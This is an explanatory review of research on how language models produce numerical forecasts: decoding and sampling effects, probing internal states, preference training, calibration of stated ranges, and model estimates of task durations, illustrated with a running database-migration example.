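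The answer also depends on the unit and on how the model splits numbers into tokens. If a model's probabilities for whole numbers followed the running example exactly, greedy decoding would return 10 days when the question asks for days, but 100 hours, or 4.2 days, when it asks for hours. In the five-answer example, a model that stored each number as a single token would return 9.

*Understanding the Relationship between Prompts and Response Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (2024) lists two common alternatives, beam search and nucleus sampling. Beam search follows several partial answers at once and returns the most probable complete answer it finds. In the five-answer example, it returns 9 if it follows two partial answers.

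Software that samples usually adjusts the probabilities first. A temperature setting T raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results, so a value below 1 favours the tokens that were already probable. Nucleus sampling, or top-p, keeps the most probable tokens until their total reaches p and discards the rest. Both can shrink the tail:

| Decoding | 9 | 12 | 15 | 18 | 100 | Mean of the answers |
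|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted sampling | 30% | 25% | 20% | 15% | 10% | 21.4 |
| Temperature 0.5 | 16% | 39% | 25% | 14% | 6% | 18.6 |
| Top-p 0.85 | 30% | 29% | 23% | 18% | 0% | 12.9 |
| Greedy | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 12.0 |

Even with unadjusted sampling, a single answer is below the mean nine times out of ten. The average of many samples approaches 21.4, but ten samples have a 35% chance of not including the 100, in which case their average would be about 12.7.

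Many models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and that text changes the probability of each possible final answer. If the reasoning lists the possible durations and calculates their probability-weighted average, the model can output 21.4, which none of the decoding rules above could have picked from the original five numbers. If the reasoning begins with "a typical migration takes about 12 days", the final answer will probably stay close to 12. Reasoning also changes what the spread between repeated answers means, because a model that correctly calculated the mean every time would give identical answers, however uncertain the duration was.

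### What the internal state contains

As a model processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers. These lists make up the model's internal state, which it uses to compute the probabilities of the next token. *Eliciting Numerical Predictive Distributions of LLMs Without Autoregression* (Piskorz, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, 2026) investigated whether this state already contains the mean, median and spread of the numbers the model might output.

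They mainly used Llama-2-7B, a small open model from 2023 that writes one digit per token. They gave it about 66,000 artificial series of numbers, such as waves and random noise, and sampled the next number in each series 100 times. They calculated the mean and median of these samples and also recorded the greedy answer. They then trained small neural networks, called probes, to predict each of these three values from the model's internal state at the end of the prompt, before it had produced any digits. One part of each probe predicts the power of ten and another predicts the value on that scale, which keeps the largest numbers from dominating the training.

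The probes got the power of ten right more than 90% of the time. For series with values between −1 and 1, their mean squared error was 0.006 for both the mean and the median, and 0.015 for the greedy answer. Guessing the average of the series so far gave errors of about 0.035 for the mean and 0.065 for the greedy answer. Piskorz and colleagues suggest that the greedy answer is harder to predict because it is a by-product of decoding digit by digit, and the example above fits this explanation.

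Other probes predicted seven quantiles. On the artificial series, their 90% intervals contained 90.5% to 91.3% of the model's samples. The researchers also used about 45,000 series from 31 real datasets, such as US births and airline passengers. There, the intervals contained 88.5% of the samples when the probes had trained on other series from the same datasets, 82.1% when the datasets were new to them, and 67.7% when they had trained only on artificial series.

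The model's internal state therefore contains much of what a user would need for a mean or a P90, but a single printed number leaves it out. Even on these simple series, the greedy answer had a mean squared error of 0.0668 against the true next value, 20% larger than the 0.0555 for the mean of the model's samples.

However, the probes predict the model's output rather than real outcomes. Their coverage is the share of the model's samples that fall inside the intervals, so a probe would be just as accurate if the model's distribution were far too optimistic. The sampled median predicted the true values as well as the sampled mean did (0.0553), which suggests that these distributions were not very skewed. The experiment therefore can't show how much of a long tail the internal state contains. Continuing a series of numbers is also quite different from answering a question about a migration.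 Finally, only people with access to a model's internals can use a probe.

### Later training makes common answers more common

After pretraining, developers usually train a model on examples of good answers and then on people's judgements of which answers are better. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe*, found that this further training concentrates a model's answers on one option. They told GPT-4o the probabilities of several options and asked it to draw one at random, repeating each request 200 times. When five options had probabilities of 40%, 30%, 15%, 10% and 5%, it returned the 40% option every time. When they changed a 70/30 split to 30/70, the model switched to the other option, so it wasn't just repeating the same letter regardless of the probabilities.

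As in Kröger and Pierrot's experiment with people, a wrong belief can't explain these answers, because the prompt gave the distribution. GPT-4o could also describe the distributions almost perfectly when asked.

Jang and colleagues measured the mismatch between a model's answers and the requested distribution as the share of probability that would have to move to make them match. In three families of small open models, this share averaged about 0.20 after pretraining and between 0.34 and 0.54 after further training. OLMo-2's developers released the model at every stage, and its mismatch rose with each one, from 0.24 to 0.32, 0.41 and 0.44. Extra pretraining alone didn't increase the mismatch in the one family where the researchers tested this. However, the tuned Llama model matched a 70/30 split better than its pretrained version did.

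If forecasts behave the same way, averaging repeated answers from a tuned model won't recover the mean, because nearly all the answers will be the same typical value. Raising the temperature doesn't help much. Jang and colleagues calculate that, for some of the distributions, restoring a 70/30 split would take a temperature of about 17, but the maximum setting is 2. Asking for step-by-step reasoning reduced GPT-4o's average mismatch only from 0.52 to 0.43. Still, the experiment tested draws from a short list of options, and it doesn't establish how far the result carries over to forecasting a duration.

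*Verbalized Sampling*, a paper on the loss of variety in tuned models, traces part of the problem to the people who rate the answers. People tend to prefer text that is familiar and easy to read, so raters may give typical answers a bonus that has nothing to do with their quality. The paper models the reward for an answer y, apart from random noise, as

r(y) = true quality(y) + α ln π(y)

where π(y) is the probability of the answer under the pretrained model and α is the strength of the bonus. The paper estimates α from HelpSteer, a dataset in which raters scored correctness and overall helpfulness separately. In 6,874 pairs of answers to the same prompt with equal correctness scores, raters tended to find the more typical answer more helpful. The estimate of α was 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which pretrained model supplied the probabilities.

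Preference training typically maximises this reward minus a penalty, with weight β, for moving away from the pretrained model. The optimal model gives each answer a probability proportional to

π(y)^γ × exp(true quality(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β

When several answers are equally good, the second factor is the same for all of them, so only π(y)^γ affects their relative probabilities. Any positive α makes γ greater than 1, which raises the probability of common answers and lowers that of rare ones.

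In the five-answer example, γ = 2 cuts the probability of 100 days from 10% to 4.4% and the mean from 21.4 to 15.8 days. At γ = 5, the mean is 10.7 days, and greedy decoding returns 9 instead of 12. For the lognormal migration, γ = 2 leaves the mode at 3.7 days but reduces the median from 10 to 6.1 days and the mean from 16.5 to 7.8. (These values of γ are only illustrations, because the estimate of α doesn't determine γ without β.)

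This makes it hard to tell a poorly chosen summary from a wrong belief. The pretrained model in this example had the right distribution, but an evaluator who samples from it after tuning will find a median of 6.1 days and conclude that the tuned model is too optimistic about migrations.

How much this applies to forecasts depends on whether raters treat different numbers as equally good. A rater who can't check a forecast may well score "10 days" and "40 days" as equally correct, and the rater's preference would then depend on which number is more typical. But if developers reward forecasts according to what later happened, the answers differ in true quality, and that difference can outweigh the bonus for typicality. The HelpSteer estimate also concerns the wording of whole answers, in which a few digits matter little, so it is good evidence that raters like typical text but only weak evidence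 that they like typical numbers.

*Verbalized Sampling* tested its proposed remedy, a prompt that asks for several answers with their probabilities, on ten models, all from 2025 or earlier. They include GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 4 Sonnet and two models that reason before answering, OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek R1. Jang and colleagues published in July 2026 but also relied mainly on older models, so neither paper establishes how strong the effect is in the models of late 2026.

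### A drift from the average towards the ideal

Sivaprasad, Kaushik and colleagues (2025) propose a different pull in *A Theory of Response Sampling in LLMs*. They argue that a model's answer reflects both what is statistically normal and what is ideal, so it shifts from the average towards the ideal.

One experiment tested whether GPT-4's answers shift towards values it has been told are good. GPT-4 was given a list of the hours 100 people spent on an invented hobby, "glubbing", and a grade for each person. The hours were drawn from a bell curve with a mean of 45. In one version more hours earned better grades, in another fewer hours did, and in a control version the best grades went to people near the average. GPT-4 was asked for the average in some conversations and for "a sample number" of hours in others. The average it gave was about 45 in every version. The sample numbers averaged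 46.7 when more hours were better, 36.5 when fewer were better, and 45.0 in the control. A bell curve's mode and median equal its mean, so a preference for either can't explain the shift.

They then took 500 familiar concepts, such as daily hours of television, and asked GPT-4 for the average, the ideal and the actual number in separate conversations. In 444 cases the answers were usable and the average differed from the ideal. The "actual" number fell on the ideal side of the average in 304 of them, or 68%, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

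In a medical test, the model played a doctor and estimated recovery times for 35 sets of four symptoms. In 26 sets, its estimate differed from its own average in the direction of the ideal recovery time. The ideal was shorter than the average in 30 of the 35 sets, so Sivaprasad and colleagues warn that such estimates would often be too short for planning hospital discharges.

A model that reported the median, without any pull towards the ideal, could also explain the results for the 500 concepts and the patients. Recovery times are usually skewed high and the ideal is usually short, so the median falls below the average, on the ideal side. The same is true of television hours. Quantities that are skewed high but for which more is better, such as savings, would separate the two explanations, because the median would lie below the average while a drift towards the ideal would push the answer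 above it. The overall count of 304 doesn't separate these quantities from the others, so the invented hobby is better evidence for the theory, although the prompt there stated the ideal.

If the drift towards a typical value is real, it would lower estimates of costs and delays but raise estimates of sales or survival times.

The drift was present before preference training and stronger after it. In Llama-3-70B, 73% of answers fell on the ideal side before this training and 78% after. The drift was generally stronger in larger models. Sivaprasad and colleagues tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 3 and models from the Mistral and Llama 2 and 3 families, all released before 2025. Their theory covers models that answer without written reasoning, so it may not describe current models that reason before answering. Neither Jang and colleagues nor *Verbalized Sampling* repeated the comparison on newer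 models.

### Could a model estimate the mean after all?

Yang argues in *Using Large Language Models as Low-Cost Statistical Estimators for Human-Response Data* (2026) that language models can, under suitable conditions, replace many surveys and experiments on people when the aim is to minimise squared error. With enough representative data, pretraining brings the model's distribution as close to the true one as the model can represent. If responses are bounded, distributions that are close enough have similar means, so the model's mean approaches the true mean, apart from an error due to what the model can't represent.

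This is consistent with the evidence for typical answers, because Yang's estimator is the mean of the learned distribution, not the number the model prints. In the five-answer example, that mean is 21.4, while greedy decoding prints 12. The mean has to be estimated separately, for example by averaging many samples. Piskorz and colleagues found that the average of the samples had a lower squared error than the greedy answer, which supports this part of the argument.

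The assumptions about training are harder to accept. Yang requires data that represent the target population and calls this the condition most likely to fail in practice. For the migration, the target population is finished jobs, but the training text mixes outcomes with plans, which lowered the mean from 16.5 to 10.1 days in the example above. The proof also covers only training that rewards accurate probabilities, which preference training doesn't necessarily do. With γ = 2, preference training would lower the mean to 7.8 days even if the pretrained model were perfect.

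The fixed limits matter most for skewed quantities. Yang shows that the remaining error in the mean is at most 2B√(2D), where B is the largest possible response and D is the extra average penalty the model incurs because its distribution isn't exactly right. This bound is useful for opinion surveys but almost uninformative for durations with a long tail. When D is only 0.001, the error on a seven-point survey scale is at most about 0.6 points. For migrations that can last up to a year, the bound allows an error of 33 days, twice the true mean, and a tighter standard inequality still allows 8 days.

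Yang also excludes quantities with infinite variance, and IT cost overruns are among these according to Flyvbjerg and colleagues' fit. Yang's worked examples use political attitudes, purchase intentions and test scores, where extremes matter much less. Even for these, Yang recommends comparing at least 500 model responses with human ones before relying on the model. For migrations, the equivalent check would compare averaged model answers with the company's records of finished jobs, using enough records to include the rare, very slow jobs.

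## What do models answer when asked outright for averages and ranges?

Asking a model explicitly for an average should remove the ambiguity of "an estimate". In the main study that did so, the answers were more often too high than too low, which a simple pull towards typical values wouldn't explain. In studies that asked for ranges, every model tested gave ranges that were too narrow. When the top of a range for a skewed quantity is too low, the mean is usually too low as well. No known study has compared a model's single-number forecasts of skewed quantities with the distributions the same model states for them, so the most direct evidence is missing.

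### Averages of pay, funding and health

In *OPENESTIMATE*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) asked six models for 178 averages that the models were unlikely to have memorised. The averages came from salaries on the job site Glassdoor (43), company funding in the investment database PitchBook (61) and measurements in NHANES, a US health survey (74). To get each average, they filtered the data by up to three randomly chosen conditions. One example is the average funding of non-technology companies outside the US with more than ten employees.

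Each model answered with a distribution instead of a single number, choosing a normal, lognormal or beta curve (a beta curve suits proportions) and setting its parameters to describe where the true average probably lay. Renda and colleagues measured how far the mean of that curve was from the true average. For comparison, they also estimated the true average by averaging a few real cases drawn at random from the same group.

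Overall, the models' knowledge was worth about five real cases. The table gives the share of questions on which o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025, was closer to the truth than the rival estimate:

| Real cases in the rival estimate | Salaries | Company funding | Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 37% | 51% | 74% |
| 10 | 22% | 51% | 60% |
| 20 | 13% | 49% | 47% |
| 30 | 9% | 51% | 38% |

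Adding cases made the baseline much harder to beat on salaries and health but not on funding, probably because funding is highly skewed. If salaries in a group were lognormal with σ = 0.3, the average of five of them would have a standard error of 14% of the true mean. If funding were lognormal with σ = 2, the standard error would be 3.3 times the true mean with five companies and still 1.3 times with thirty. It is therefore much easier to match the accuracy of an average of five companies' funding than that of an average of five salaries.

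The same caution applies to the study's other score, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS), which grades the whole curve by how much probability it puts far from the truth. Leaving out the smallest model, which misread units, the models' scores on funding were between 1% better and 13% worse than those of the five-case baseline. On salaries they were 2.4 to 4.6 times as bad. This difference doesn't show that the models know more about funding than about pay. But when Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's curve with data from thirty real companies, the estimate was better than one from the companies alone in 82% of the funding comparisons.

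To find whether the errors were too high or too low, they divided each curve into four equally probable parts and counted how often the true average fell in each. For every model family, the true average fell in the lowest part more than a quarter of the time, so the models tended to overestimate. On funding, it also fell too often in the highest part, which means many other answers were far too low.

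This counts against the simple theory that models report typical values and therefore underestimate averages. Salaries and most health measurements are not very skewed, so the theory predicts only small errors there and can't explain answers that are too high. Funding is the better test because a model that gave a typical company's funding would nearly always fall below the average, but the errors went in both directions.

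One possible explanation for the funding results is that a few giant companies dominate the averages. A group's average is lower than its description would suggest if the group happens to contain no giant, and far higher if it contains one. A model that based its estimates only on what is normal for each kind of company would overestimate most groups and badly underestimate a few. Compression would also produce errors in both directions. The counts can't distinguish these explanations. A miss of $1 million also counts the same as a miss of $100 million, so a model could overestimate most of the averages and still underestimate their sum.

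### Uncertainty about an average and spread across cases

The prompt in this study is ambiguous about which kind of number the models should give. Renda and colleagues told the models to describe their uncertainty about the group's average, not the variation between individual cases. To set a lognormal curve, the models were to choose its median first and then take the logarithm. That instruction is sound, because this median is the middle of the plausible values for the average. But a warning about units in the same prompt gives the example "I think the typical company has raised about 3.5 million dollars." The amount a typical company has raised is a mode or median across companies, which can be a small fraction of the average.

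Suppose a model follows the example literally, setting the median of its curve at $3.5 million and σ at 0.5, a value within the range the prompt calls typical. The mean of its curve is then $4.0 million. If funding across companies is lognormal with a median of $3.5 million and σ = 1.5, the true average is $10.8 million, which lies beyond the 98th percentile of the model's curve. The model would look both poorly informed and overconfident about the average, even though its figure for the typical company was exactly right. An alternative version of the prompt describes the mean as "the most likely value", which is the definition of the mode.

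The wording of the prompt may therefore explain some of the underestimates of funding, but not the overestimates, because both slips push the answer down. This makes the overestimates stronger evidence against a general tendency towards low values.

The distinction also matters outside this study, because the range for an average can be much narrower than the range for a single outcome. Suppose a company has records of 400 migrations like the one in the running example. The average is about 16.5 days, with a 90% range of roughly 14.7 to 18.3 days, but the 90% range for the next migration is 1.9 to 52 days. A user who asks "how long do these migrations take?" could want either range, and a model's answer of "15 to 18 days" would be good for the average but far too narrow for the next migration.

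### Ranges that miss too often

In *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs*, Hobor, Brcic and colleagues (2026) put 400 questions about populations to eleven models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The questions covered personality traits, the NHANES health data, health statistics by country, and jobs and pay. For each question, the models gave a value and a 95% interval. The intervals contained the truth 9% to 44% of the time, depending on the model and its reasoning setting. They would typically need to be two to five times as wide to reach 95%.

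Another misunderstanding about what the range was for may explain part of this shortfall. At least some of the prompts asked for a "95% confidence interval", which is also the standard name for the range that expresses a survey's sampling error. A survey of 500 people that finds a rate of 50% has a sampling error of about four percentage points either way. A model that reproduced the survey's interval would give a range of about that width, however poor its own estimate of the rate. This probably doesn't explain the whole shortfall, because other studies with clearer wording also found that models' ranges were too narrow.

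Larger models did better. Claude Opus 4.5's intervals contained the truth 43% of the time, against 10% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. More reasoning did not consistently help. GPT-5.2's median error fell from 71% at the lowest reasoning setting to 37% at the highest, but Claude Opus 4.5's stayed near 23%. Across all the reasoning models, intervals became wider at higher settings but did not contain the truth significantly more often. Comparisons between settings are also unreliable for some models, because at low settings they failed to answer many questions and the ones they answered were easier.

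The models tended to underestimate how common things are in the NHANES data. Their median answer was 18.0%, while the median true rate was 40.3%. Renda and colleagues had found overestimates with data from the same survey, but they asked a different mix of questions that included averages such as weight and cholesterol. The direction of the error evidently depends on the subject of the question. The low rates look like errors in the estimates themselves rather than a result of reporting the mode or median, because the models' stated ranges were so narrow that the mode, median and mean within them could hardly differ.

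All of these questions concern facts about groups. *QuantSightBench* (Qin and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested forecasts of single outcomes, which are closer to what a planner needs. It used 1,000 questions drawn from news articles, such as the size of the 2025 shortfall in silver supply. The answers became known between September 2025 and January 2026, after the models had finished training. The models could search about 320,000 older articles before giving a median and a 90% interval.

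None of the eleven models reached 90%. Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest at 79.1%, followed by Grok 4 at 76.4% and GPT-5.4 at 75.3%. DeepSeek v3.2 was lowest at 61.5%. These models are several months older than the strongest ones of late 2026, and newer versions usually did better than older ones from the same company, so the gap may have narrowed. In a version with background text but no search, more reasoning generally helped. Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 65% at the lowest setting to 73% at the highest, but GPT-5.1 did best at the medium setting.

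Coverage was worse for large numbers. Most models exceeded 80% when the true answer was between 1 and 10, but most fell below 65% when it was above 100,000, and several fell below 50%. This comparison has two weaknesses as evidence of a failure on long tails. First, the size of a number depends on its unit. The silver shortfall is 117.6 in millions of ounces but 117,600,000 in ounces. Second, sorting questions by their outcomes lowers any forecaster's coverage among the largest outcomes. A perfect 90% interval for the migration runs from 1.9 to 52 days, so its coverage is zero among migrations that took more than 52 days. Sorting by the forecast median would avoid this second problem.

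### What a narrow range does to the mean

A range whose upper end is too low gives too little probability to the slowest jobs, which contribute a large share of the mean. For a lognormal quantity, the median and the upper end of the range determine the implied mean. If U is the upper end of a 90% interval, with 5% above it, then σ = ln(U ÷ median) ÷ 1.645, and the mean is the median times exp(σ²/2). With a median of 10 days, an upper end of 52 days gives a mean of 16.5 days, while an upper end of 22.8 days gives a mean of 11.3 days.

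Coverage alone can't reveal this, because it counts misses without recording which side they fall on. In the table, all four forecasters state a 90% interval for migrations whose true median is 10 days with σ = 1. The last three have the same coverage:

| Forecaster | Stated 90% interval (days) | Outcomes below it | Outcomes above it | Coverage | Implied mean (days) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 1.9 to 52 | 5% | 5% | 90% | 16.5 |
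| Right median, too narrow | 4.4 to 22.8 | 21% | 21% | 59% | 11.3 |
| Right width, too low | 0.5 to 12.6 | under 1% | 41% | 59% | 4.0 |
| Right width, too high | 8.0 to 214 | 41% | under 1% | 59% | 68.0 |

Widths here are on the log scale. An evaluator who knew only the 59% could not tell whether a budget based on the forecasts would be a quarter of the right amount or four times that amount. Neither Hobor and colleagues nor Qin and Andriushchenko report how many misses fell above the intervals and how many fell below, though both have the data.

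The second forecaster misses equally often above and below its interval. Its mean is still 31% too low, because outcomes can fall months above the interval but only a few days below it. Equal misses on the two sides are reassuring about the median but are weak evidence about the mean, which still has to be checked with the ratio of totals from the outcome test.

A model may state a narrow range because its belief is narrow or because it reports only part of a wider belief. *LLMs are Overconfident* (Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues, 2025) found some evidence for the second explanation. The study used 500 test questions that call for a power of ten, such as how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. The 90% intervals stated by GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, contained the answer 63% of the time. Intervals built from the probabilities the model gave to each possible answer contained it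 85% of the time. The stated intervals barely changed when the model was asked for 95% or 99% certainty, and contained the answer 59% and 64% of the time.

Epstein and colleagues propose that a model uses only a slice of its own distribution for each answer. The slice always holds the same share of the probability, but its position varies between answers. If that share were 65%, a model with a perfect distribution for the migration would give means that averaged about 12 days, even if it calculated the mean of each slice correctly. Asking explicitly for the mean would then not be enough to get 16.5 days.

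The theory fits the flat coverage, but other explanations would too. For example, the model may have learned how wide intervals usually are and write one of that width whatever percentage the user names. On a score that also penalises width, the wider intervals did worse than the stated ones at 90% but better at 95% and 99%.

### When the upper range is too high

More capable models sometimes err in the other direction. Merrill, Lee and Karger (2026), in *Is Capability a Liability?*, tested up to 29 models on series that grow faster and faster and may then collapse, such as epidemics and runaway prices. The models gave five quantiles, from P10 to P90. One dataset covered 1,339 measles seasons in US states between 1928 and 1962. Given case counts for the first 12 weeks of each season, the models forecast the weeks that followed.

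More capable models made more accurate forecasts two weeks ahead (a rank correlation of +0.64 between capability and accuracy) but less accurate ones twenty weeks ahead (−0.41). The worse results at twenty weeks came mainly from the P90. The more capable models extended the growth further and set the P90 well above what happened in an ordinary season. The score for a P90 penalises underestimation nine times as heavily as overestimation, so setting it somewhat too high adds little to the penalty, but these models set it so high that they still scored worse. A P90 that high implies a mean that is too high, unless the rest of the distribution compensates.

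The effect didn't appear when growth was steady, even if a collapse followed, or for influenza, whose epidemics rise less steeply. Ignorance alone doesn't explain it. Claude Opus 4.6, forecasting Brazilian prices in the late 1980s, wrote that a currency reform could stabilise them, but still followed the trend and gave medians about seven million times too high. Merrill and colleagues chose the price series because the growth had ended, so any forecast of further growth looks worse than it may have been at the time. The measles seasons are fairer evidence because the researchers didn't select them this way.

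These results show that models don't always understate the upper tail. They don't imply that a model will overestimate how long a database migration takes, because a migration has no exponential trend to extend. They also show how much the choice of score matters. When Merrill and colleagues reduced forecasts from their simulated strategy games to probabilities of passing a single threshold, the more capable models scored better.

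### The comparison nobody seems to have made

Applying the consistency test to skewed quantities would answer the question directly. No known study compares a language model's point forecasts of such quantities with the mode, median and mean of the distributions the same model states for them.

Piskorz and colleagues calculated means and medians from repeated samples but never asked the model to describe a distribution. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments*, asked models for both the average and the spread of people's moral ratings. Asking for the standard deviation, or for the share of people giving each rating, recovered the range of human opinion better than sampling the model repeatedly. The ratings were limited to a scale from −4 to +4, so a rare extreme could not pull the mean far from the median.

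In an older study, *What Are the Odds?*, Paruchuri, Garrison and colleagues (2024) tested whether models can work with skewed distributions. They described twelve kinds of distribution, including the lognormal, and asked for the percentile of a given value. Gemini 1.0 Ultra was off by 16.5 percentile points on average. Errors were smallest for the uniform distribution (0.5 points) and the normal (2.3), which suggests that models of the time had more trouble with other shapes. The study did not require models to calculate a mean, and current models are far better at mathematics.

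The missing experiment is not difficult. Researchers would need a few hundred finished jobs of several kinds, such as migrations, repairs and insurance claims, with outcomes that the model can't have seen in training. For each job, they would ask the model for "an estimate", the mean, the median, the most likely value and a full distribution, each in a separate conversation. The prompt for the distribution would have to make clear that it should cover the possible outcomes of this one job, not the average of all such jobs.

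They would also have to repeat the plain request many times and keep the spread of those answers separate from the distribution the model states. *Verbalized Sampling* and the work of Jang and colleagues give reasons to expect the two to differ. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) treats the gap between the probabilities a model can state and those it samples from as a general fault of language models.

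The stated distribution needs to include high percentiles to put useful limits on the mean. Suppose a model correctly gives P10, P25, the median, P75 and P90 for the migration. Those five numbers are compatible with any mean from 10.7 days upwards, because they don't limit how long the slowest tenth of cases could take. If the model also gives P95, P99 and a maximum of one year, the mean must lie between 12 and 24 days. This puts it at least 2 days above the median of 10, whereas the first five percentiles alone allow a gap of only 0.7 days.

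With the records of the finished jobs, the answers would separate faults that look identical when a user sees only "10 days":

| Plain "estimate" | Asked for the mean | Mean of the stated distribution | Mean of the records | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 16.5 | 16.5 | 16.5 | The model takes "an estimate" to be a median |
| 10 | 10 | 16.5 | 16.5 | The model doesn't average over its own distribution |
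| 10 | 11.3 | 11.3 | 16.5 | The distribution has the right median but is too narrow |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 16.5 | The model reports a mean, but its distribution is too optimistic |

The researchers should also include savings or other skewed quantities for which more is better, because durations and costs alone can't distinguish a pull towards the median from the drift towards the ideal that Sivaprasad and colleagues describe. Ages at death would also be useful. Early deaths pull the mean below the median, so a model that reports medians should give answers above the mean.

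The researchers could also put the true distribution in the prompt, as Kröger and Pierrot did with people, and ask the model to estimate the next outcome. A model that still answered "10 days" for the migration would be choosing the median even though it could calculate the mean from the prompt. If it answered 16.5 days with the distribution but 10 without it, the researchers should look for the fault in what it had learned about migrations.

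## Are models' forecasts of durations too low?

Language models' forecasts are usually not too low for a typical job. In most published tests, the models overestimated durations more often than they underestimated them. However, these tests mostly counted or ranked individual errors, and a model can overestimate the time needed for most jobs while greatly underestimating the total for all of them.

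The tests also differed in whether models forecast how long a person would take or how long they would take themselves as agents, carrying out a task step by step with tools such as a web browser or a command line. Training text contains a lot about how long people take but very little about how fast a particular model runs, so a model's forecast of its own time can be too high for reasons unrelated to whether it reports the mode, median or mean.

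### How long people take

Anthropic's *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations* (2025) compared forecasts with the hours developers logged on 1,000 tickets from open-source software projects. A ticket is a short description of a bug or a requested feature, and these tickets also had the developers' own time estimates. Claude Sonnet 4.5 saw only the title and description. Its prompt asked for a number without any explanation, ended with "Estimate (hours):", and didn't specify a mode, a median or a mean.

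| Forecaster | Rank correlation with actual time | Correlation of the logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| Developers | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.44 | 0.46 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, shown ten examples | 0.39 | 0.48 |

The rank correlation measures how well a forecaster orders the tickets by length. The other column also takes account of the ratios between their lengths. Claude ordered the tickets almost as well as the developers did, although the developers knew the code and had seen how long similar jobs took. Anthropic also found that Claude was more prone to overestimate than the developers were, and that its forecasts were much more compressed, with short tickets forecast too long and long ones too short.

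Neither correlation can detect a shortfall in the total. Suppose a model forecasts three tasks as follows:

| Task | Actual hours | Forecast hours | Forecast ÷ actual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small fix | 1 | 2 | 2.0 |
| New feature | 4 | 4 | 1.0 |
| Rewrite | 40 | 12 | 0.3 |
| Total | 45 | 18 | 0.4 |

Only one of the three forecasts is too low, and the ratios of forecast to actual hours average 1.1, which makes the forecasts look slightly too high. The forecasts are in the same order as the actual hours, so the rank correlation is 1. The correlation of the logarithms also rounds to 1.00, because each forecast is close to twice the square root of the actual hours, a relationship that is a straight line on the log scale. But a team that reserved 18 hours for this work would need 45.

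Anthropic used Claude's estimates to extrapolate to the whole US economy. It infers from Claude's overestimates that real tasks may be slightly shorter than Claude estimates. That is reasonable for the typical task, but it doesn't follow for the average duration, which depends heavily on the long tasks that Claude underestimates.

Compression isn't always a fault, though. Suppose two tickets have the same description, but one takes an hour and the other takes nine. A forecaster who has only the description and wants the mean should forecast five hours for each. That overestimates the short ticket and underestimates the long one, but the total of ten hours is right. Claude had less information than the developers, so even perfect forecasts of the mean would have varied less than the developers' forecasts. Most of them would also have been too high, because a few long tasks usually raise the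 mean above most durations.

The pattern Anthropic describes therefore fits both a badly informed forecaster who reports means and one who forecasts 12 hours when the mean is 40. To tell them apart, an evaluator should group the tickets by forecast instead of by actual time. If tickets forecast at 12 hours take 12 hours on average, the compression is harmless, but if they average 40, a budget based on the forecasts will be too low.

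### What ten examples changed

Anthropic also tried giving Claude ten tickets with their true durations before asking about a new one. The correlation of the logarithms rose, but the rank correlation fell. The first gives extra weight to very short and very long tickets, while the second treats every position in the order alike. The examples may therefore have improved the estimates for very short and very long tickets while making the order in the middle worse.

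The changes are also small. With 1,000 tickets, each correlation has a standard error of about 0.03, so the gain of 0.02 could be chance. The drop of 0.05 is somewhat less likely to be chance, especially because both versions used the same tickets.

The effect on the total matters more for a budget, and neither correlation measures it. Ten examples could plausibly correct a model's estimate for a typical ticket without much improving its estimate of the average. If ticket times were as skewed as those of the migrations in the running example, a random set of ten would often include none of the very slow tickets that account for much of the total time.

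### Comparisons with estimates instead of records

In February 2026, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, used GPT-5 to estimate how long work would have taken without AI. Seven of its technical staff had done the work with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. GPT-5 read a condensed record of each session, including the resulting code, and estimated how long the successful parts would have taken an experienced engineer who knew the project.

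METR checked the method on 34 sessions for which staff had given their own estimates. The logarithms of GPT-5's estimates and the staff's had a correlation of 0.83, and GPT-5's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the staff's. GPT-5's estimate was longer in most of the sessions.

METR notes that 0.83 is higher than the 0.67 that Anthropic reported for developers, but the two figures measure different things. The developers in Anthropic's test predicted logged hours before doing the work. GPT-5 could see the finished code, and METR compared GPT-5's figures with other estimates rather than measured times, since nobody had done the same work without AI. The 0.83 therefore shows that GPT-5 and the staff agreed about which jobs were bigger, not that either was right about the hours.

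METR gives several explanations for the longer estimates. GPT-5 tended to count a task as successful when the user simply left the session. It rated each session separately, so it could include work that a later session undid. The staff were also specialists in their own tasks and faster than a generic experienced engineer.

The human figures could also be lower than the true means. If the staff gave medians for jobs with σ = 1, a judge that reported the correct means would give figures 65% higher and appear to overestimate. METR's explanations are probably more important, but its comparison can't rule this one out.

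*BRIDGE* (Liu, Gala and colleagues, 2026) asked Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 to estimate how long humans would take to complete two sets of tasks. One was SWE-bench Verified, 500 real software problems that annotators had sorted into four time bands, from under 15 minutes to over 4 hours. Both models gave compressed estimates that separated the longer bands poorly, even though the prompt told them to "err slightly toward higher estimates when uncertain" because engineers usually underestimate. Because of that instruction, we can't tell from this comparison which way the models lean by themselves.

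The prompt also gave reference times for problems of different difficulty, and the highest was an open-ended "240+ minutes". A model that stays near these times will have trouble producing the very long estimates needed for an accurate total.

The other set was Cybench, which consists of challenges from hacking competitions. Both models ranked the challenges roughly correctly but consistently forecast longer times than the actual ones. However, the actual times are those of the first team to solve each challenge, while the prompt asked about an experienced researcher working alone. The fastest of many competitors is much quicker than a typical one. If ten competitors each had a median time of 10 hours with σ = 1, the first to finish would typically need only 2.2 hours, so a perfect forecast of one competitor's median would look 4.5 times too high.

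Liu and colleagues also left out the challenges that no AI model had solved, because their method can't handle them. Those challenges are probably among the longest, and compressed forecasts are most likely to be too low for the longest tasks. Leaving them out would therefore make the models' forecasts look higher than they would on the full set.

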